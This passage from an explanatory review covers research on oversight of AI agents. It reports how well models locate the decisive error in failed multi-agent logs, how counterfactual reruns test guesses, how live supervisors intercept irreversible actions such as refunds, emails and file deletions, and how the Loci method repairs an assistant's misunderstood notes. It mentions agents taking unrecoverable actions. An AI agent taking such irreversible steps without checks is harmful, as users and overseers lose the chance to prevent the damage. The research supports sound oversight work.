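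Part of the gap also comes from how the two scores are calculated. To find the first error, a checker has to judge that step and every step before it correctly. If it judged each step correctly 90% of the time, independently of the others, it would find a first error at the fifth step only 59% of the time. But mistaking a neutral step for a helpful one lowers the labeling score and not the first-error score. The weakest model in the study did slightly better at finding first errors (37.5%) than at labeling steps (35.3%).

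Like the ProcessBench score, the first-error score counts failures to detect errors as well as failures to locate them. Even the strongest models called too many steps helpful, so they sometimes missed errors altogether. Turning on reasoning improved Gemini's labeling by only 3.3 percentage points but its first-error score by 10.8.

### Changing a step and running the task again

An overseer can test a guess about the decisive step by changing that step and rerunning the task. Ma and colleagues automated this in four stages.

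1. A language model splits the log into separate attempts wherever the agents made a new plan.
2. For each attempt, it names a suspected step or agent and explains why.
3. It rewrites the plan or an instruction to one of the agents.
4. The system restores everything before the change and lets the agents continue from there.

If the agents now succeed, that supports the guess, while failure counts against it only if they carried out the change faithfully. These tests settled between 30% and 60% of the guesses, depending on task difficulty. The changes turned 18% of the failed attempts into successes on one set of tasks and 28% on another.

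A successful rerun doesn't show that the changed step was the only cause of the failure. Ma and colleagues found that several different changes could each repair the same run. The second try may also have succeeded by luck. Canale and Soulis control for luck by restoring the state before the suspected step and letting the agent continue five times with a new action and five times with the original one. Their score is the difference between the two success rates. If four of five runs succeed with the new action and one of five succeeds with the original, the new action scores 60 percentage points (80% minus 20%).

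Researchers tested 13 models on 62 failures in a simulated online shop, where agents handled refunds, product recalls and damaged stock. For each failure, the model read a log, which averaged 66 steps, and could replace one action. Grok 4.7 had the highest score, 51.3 points, but the differences between models were too uncertain to rank them. When the researchers made a strong model change the last step instead of one it had chosen, its score fell by 17.1 points, so the choice of step mattered.

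This result looks much better than the scores on Who&When, but a model gets credit for picking any step from which it can rescue the run, even if the original mistake came earlier. It also has to supply a good replacement action, so the score combines localization with repair. The test also doesn't represent weak oversight well, because the researchers deliberately used small models as the agents that failed.

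Testing by intervention can take many extra steps. Canale and Soulis needed ten continuations to score one suggestion, which could mean about 330 additional steps for a change halfway through a 66-step run. Chen and colleagues gained only three percentage points in accuracy from re-running suspected steps, so fuller logs gave much more improvement for the effort in their study.

### When nobody can repeat an action

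The test also requires an environment that the overseer can restore. In the simulated shop, a program repeats all the earlier actions and confirms that each has exactly the same result. For computer-use agents, Zhang and colleagues repeated the original actions in a virtual machine. They then told the agent to check for side effects of the failed attempt and do only the recovery needed before trying the corrected approach.

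In real use, an agent may have sent an email or deleted a file that nobody can recover. The overseer can still investigate in a copy of the system, if one exists, but can prevent the damage only by stepping in before the agent acts.

Canale and Soulis tested this too. Five models supervised recorded runs and saw each refund, email or other irreversible action before it took effect. They could replace one action per run, but lost five points for interrupting. The supervisors did not know which runs would fail, and 25 of the 87 runs succeeded.

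GPT-6.1 Sol was among the best models at diagnosing failures afterward but the worst live supervisor, scoring 14.5 points lower on the same runs. One of the two best live supervisors was a small open model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. A live supervisor first has to detect that there is a problem, which is already given when a model reads the log of a failed run. The live supervisor also lacks the later consequences that might reveal the mistake, and in this test it could act only just before an irreversible action.

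### How much localization helps recovery

Retrying from an earlier step may achieve little if the agents still lack what they need. Sun and colleagues tested a repair system that checks results during the run, keeps those that are still valid and adds missing work, such as another search for places to stay. On 9,000 tasks, agents completed 58.0% correctly without repair, 58.2% with a method that repeatedly rolls back and retries, and 84.8% with the new system, which used 13% fewer tokens than the rollback method. Because the system changes detection, planning and repair together, we can't tell from the gain how much localization contributed.

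*Where Did We Go Wrong?* (Morosini, Sun and Perakis, 2026) separates these effects in conversations where an assistant misunderstands the user. Suppose a user wants a flight "not before 6 p.m." and the assistant notes that the flight must leave before 6 p.m. Every flight it then suggests will be wrong. When the user rejects a suggestion, the assistant learns that it has made a mistake but not which of its notes is wrong.

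Their method, Loci, calculates which notes would be wrong for each option the user might want. A note's score is the total probability of the options it rules out. Suppose three flights are still possible after the rejection, with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If the note about the departure time rules out the first and third, it scores 0.7. If a note that the flight must be direct rules out the second and third, it scores 0.4. The scores add up to more than 1 because both notes are wrong if the user wants the third flight.

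Loci deletes high-scoring notes, asks the user about middling ones and keeps low-scoring ones. The researchers tested it in a game where the assistant asks yes-or-no questions to guess what the user has in mind. In one version they planted misunderstandings, and in the other the misunderstandings came from a small Llama model. At the highest rate of planted errors, the note Loci ranked first was wrong in 74.4% of failures, compared with 62.8% for the best alternative. The table gives the average number of further interactions needed after a failure.

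| Method of recovery | Planted errors | Natural errors |
|---|---|---|
| Start over | 63.8 | 41.8 |
| Check notes with the user, latest first | 13.8 | 20.2 |
| Check notes with the user, in Loci's order | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| Delete, check or keep notes according to Loci's scores | 10.0 | 8.1 |

The second and third methods repair notes in the same way, so the difference between them comes from localization. With natural errors, Loci's order reduced interactions by about 41%, and its more flexible repair method reduced the remaining interactions by 32%. With planted errors, the gain from localization was smaller, at 11% over the best alternative order.

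The Llama model was bad at finding its own misunderstandings. When it ranked its own notes, recovery took much longer, and using Loci's order instead reduced the number of interactions by 41.1%. Morosini and colleagues suggest that the original misunderstanding may also mislead the model when it looks for the mistake, which would be a reason to have a separate system look for it.

Loci needs a complete list of what the user might want and assumes that the user doesn't change their mind. The simulated users also always answered checks correctly. Localization helped less when the assistant could easily recover lost information. In conversations about requests such as finding a cheap hotel in a particular area, recovery took 2.63 interactions with Loci and 3.17 when the assistant started over. Starting over took fewer interactions than checking the notes one by one in any of the simpler orders.
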